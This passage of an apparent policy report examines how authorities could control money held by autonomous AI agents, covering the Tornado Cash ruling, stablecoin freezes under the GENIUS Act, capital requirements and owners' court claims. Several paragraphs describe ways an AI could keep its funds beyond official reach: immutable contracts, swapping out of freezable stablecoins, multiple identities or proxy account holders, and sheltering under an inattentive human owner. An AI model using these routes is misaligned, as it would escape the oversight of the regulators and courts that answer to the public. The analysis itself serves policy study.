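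The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Government lawyers argued in a notice to the trial court that there was nothing left to decide (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, 2025). The users replied that the Treasury could simply list it again. In April, two years and eight months after the sanctions began, the judge ruled that they had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025).

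The ruling gives AI-controlled wealth only limited protection, because it concerns code rather than cryptocurrency. Willett accepts that people can own money and bank deposits, so the newsletter's $2 million is property even if nobody owns the program that spends it. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning seems not to apply to DAOs that keep some control over their services. An agent that can rewrite its own code, like an Automaton, is also very different from the unchangeable programs in the case. The appeals court also left open whether the DAO behind Tornado Cash was an entity that the Treasury could sanction.

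Still, an AI could use the same technique by locking its savings in an unchangeable program that paid its hosting company a fixed sum every month. The coins would still be property, but no judge could order anyone to release them, because nobody would be able to. The AI couldn't change the arrangement either, so it couldn't redirect the payments if its host went out of business. The authorities' power to intervene would depend largely on which coins the AI had locked up.

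### Freezing stablecoins

The issuer of a stablecoin can usually stop a wallet from moving its coins, even if only the holder has the key. On 9 November 2026, Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, blocked five addresses that held about $24.35 million, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). All five restrictions took effect in the same batch of Ethereum transactions, and the network processes a new batch about every 12 seconds. A freeze could therefore catch even a very fast AI if the AI didn't anticipate it.

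The *GENIUS Act*, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires American stablecoin issuers to be able to seize, freeze or burn (destroy) their coins when they receive a lawful order. The requirement takes effect no later than January 2027. Exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's coins in the United States unless that issuer can and will obey such orders. An order must come from a court or a federal agency with the authority to issue it, identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal.

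The act ensures that an order will work, but a judge who wanted to freeze the newsletter's stablecoins would still need grounds from elsewhere in the law, such as a tax debt or an offence. The act also doesn't change the Treasury's powers over dollar stablecoins.

*GENIUS Act Summary* (2025) notes that the act treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, so they have to watch for money laundering as banks do. But Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that under a rule proposed in April, some duties, such as checking customers and reporting suspicious activity, would cover only people who deal with the issuer directly. Issuers would still have to be able to block coins after any later transfer. An issuer might therefore freeze an AI's wallet without knowing that an AI controlled it, or who owned the AI. The Treasury was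 collecting comments on the rule until June 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), it plans to allow twelve months after the final version before the rule takes effect, which can't be before mid-2027.

An AI could reduce the risk of a freeze by swapping its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. But the prices of both swing widely, and a bad month could halve its savings, which would be a larger loss than most fines.

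### Making an AI put money at risk

Some proposals would create new remedies for agents that nobody takes responsibility for. Qu and colleagues consider giving an agent limited legal personality, so that victims could sue it and a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They reject full personality because the people who profit from an agent could use it to shift the blame. They would instead attach legal duties to the agent's funds, which a court could freeze or seize. People who materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it would also remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

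Keeping people liable is the better half of this plan. Qu and colleagues say that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet under the blockchain's own rules, so the authorities might win a claim to money they couldn't reach. A developer is much easier to reach, and one who takes a share of the agent's income leaves a trail of payments. Someone who releases an agent as an experiment and takes no money would be harder to trace and might not care about the legal risk. If all copies of an agent draw on a single wallet, one freeze could cut off funds to all of them, but if each has its own, the authorities have to find every wallet. Qu and colleagues expect shared or partly shared wallets to come first.

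Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks whether agents that can't be traced to an accountable person or company should have to hold capital that they could lose, much as banks do. Pearson offers this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. Such a requirement could change an agent's behaviour only if the agent kept the same identity over time, valued money, and held the money where a court could take it.

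The best argument for allowing courts to seize an AI agent's capital comes from shipping. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay the people it has harmed, even if the owner is bankrupt or unknown. An agent's capital could compensate victims in the same way, even if the threat of losing it did not deter the agent.

Deterrence is more doubtful. A bond deters an agent only if its value, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds what the agent would gain by misbehaving. Suppose an agent could make $10,000 by cheating a supplier, with a 5% chance of losing its bond. The bond would have to be more than $200,000. An agent with only $50,000 could still expect to profit from cheating, because no court can take more than it has. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Pearson also cites a 2011 UNODC finding that the authorities seize less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds, which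 suggests that even 5% may be optimistic.

An agent that couldn't afford a large bond could buy insurance instead. The insurer would have good reason to study the agent's record and charge more if it was reckless, but this works only if the record stays attached to the agent. Pearson mainly worries that the AI that makes a decision can be separated from the legal identity that pays for it. An agent could trade under several identities and abandon one after a large claim. It could also pay somebody with no savings to open an account, leaving victims to sue that person. Pearson concludes that having capital at risk might make a mostly well-behaved agent more careful, but would probably not restrain a malicious one.

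An AI that saves honestly harms nobody, so it would never lose the bond it posted under a capital requirement. If it had to lock up 20% of its assets, a $2 million business would have $400,000 less to spend on servers, which would slow it down somewhat. In return, the AI would get a recognised right to the other $1.6 million, which today belongs to a woman who could take it back. Pearson also fears that the agents most eager for money would end up with most of it.

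### The owner's day in court

The newsletter has an owner, and she would fight to keep her $2 million. The six people who sued over Tornado Cash pursued their case for more than two years, even though they didn't own any of its code. The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, or for public use without fair payment. The owner could show the judge her tax returns and a list of satisfied subscribers, and she would very likely win.

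The owner's resistance might even help the authorities. Once she hires a lawyer, goes through the accounts and swears that the money is hers, she is no longer an absent owner. She may find out what the AI has been renting and stop it herself. If she approves of the rentals, however, the spending becomes her own choice, and the law gives wide protection to people who spend lawfully earned money on computers.

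An AI with no owner is in a weaker position because nobody can file a claim for its money. A government with any plausible case would probably win by default, as the CFTC did. An AI's fortune is therefore safest in a company whose human owner benefits from the profits and rarely questions how it is run.

A legislature could weaken that protection without taking anyone's money. It could require the owner of any large business to review what software spends on her behalf, and let a court appoint a temporary receiver if she didn't. Nobody would have to prove that the money came from crime, and an owner who objected could end the case by reviewing her accounts.
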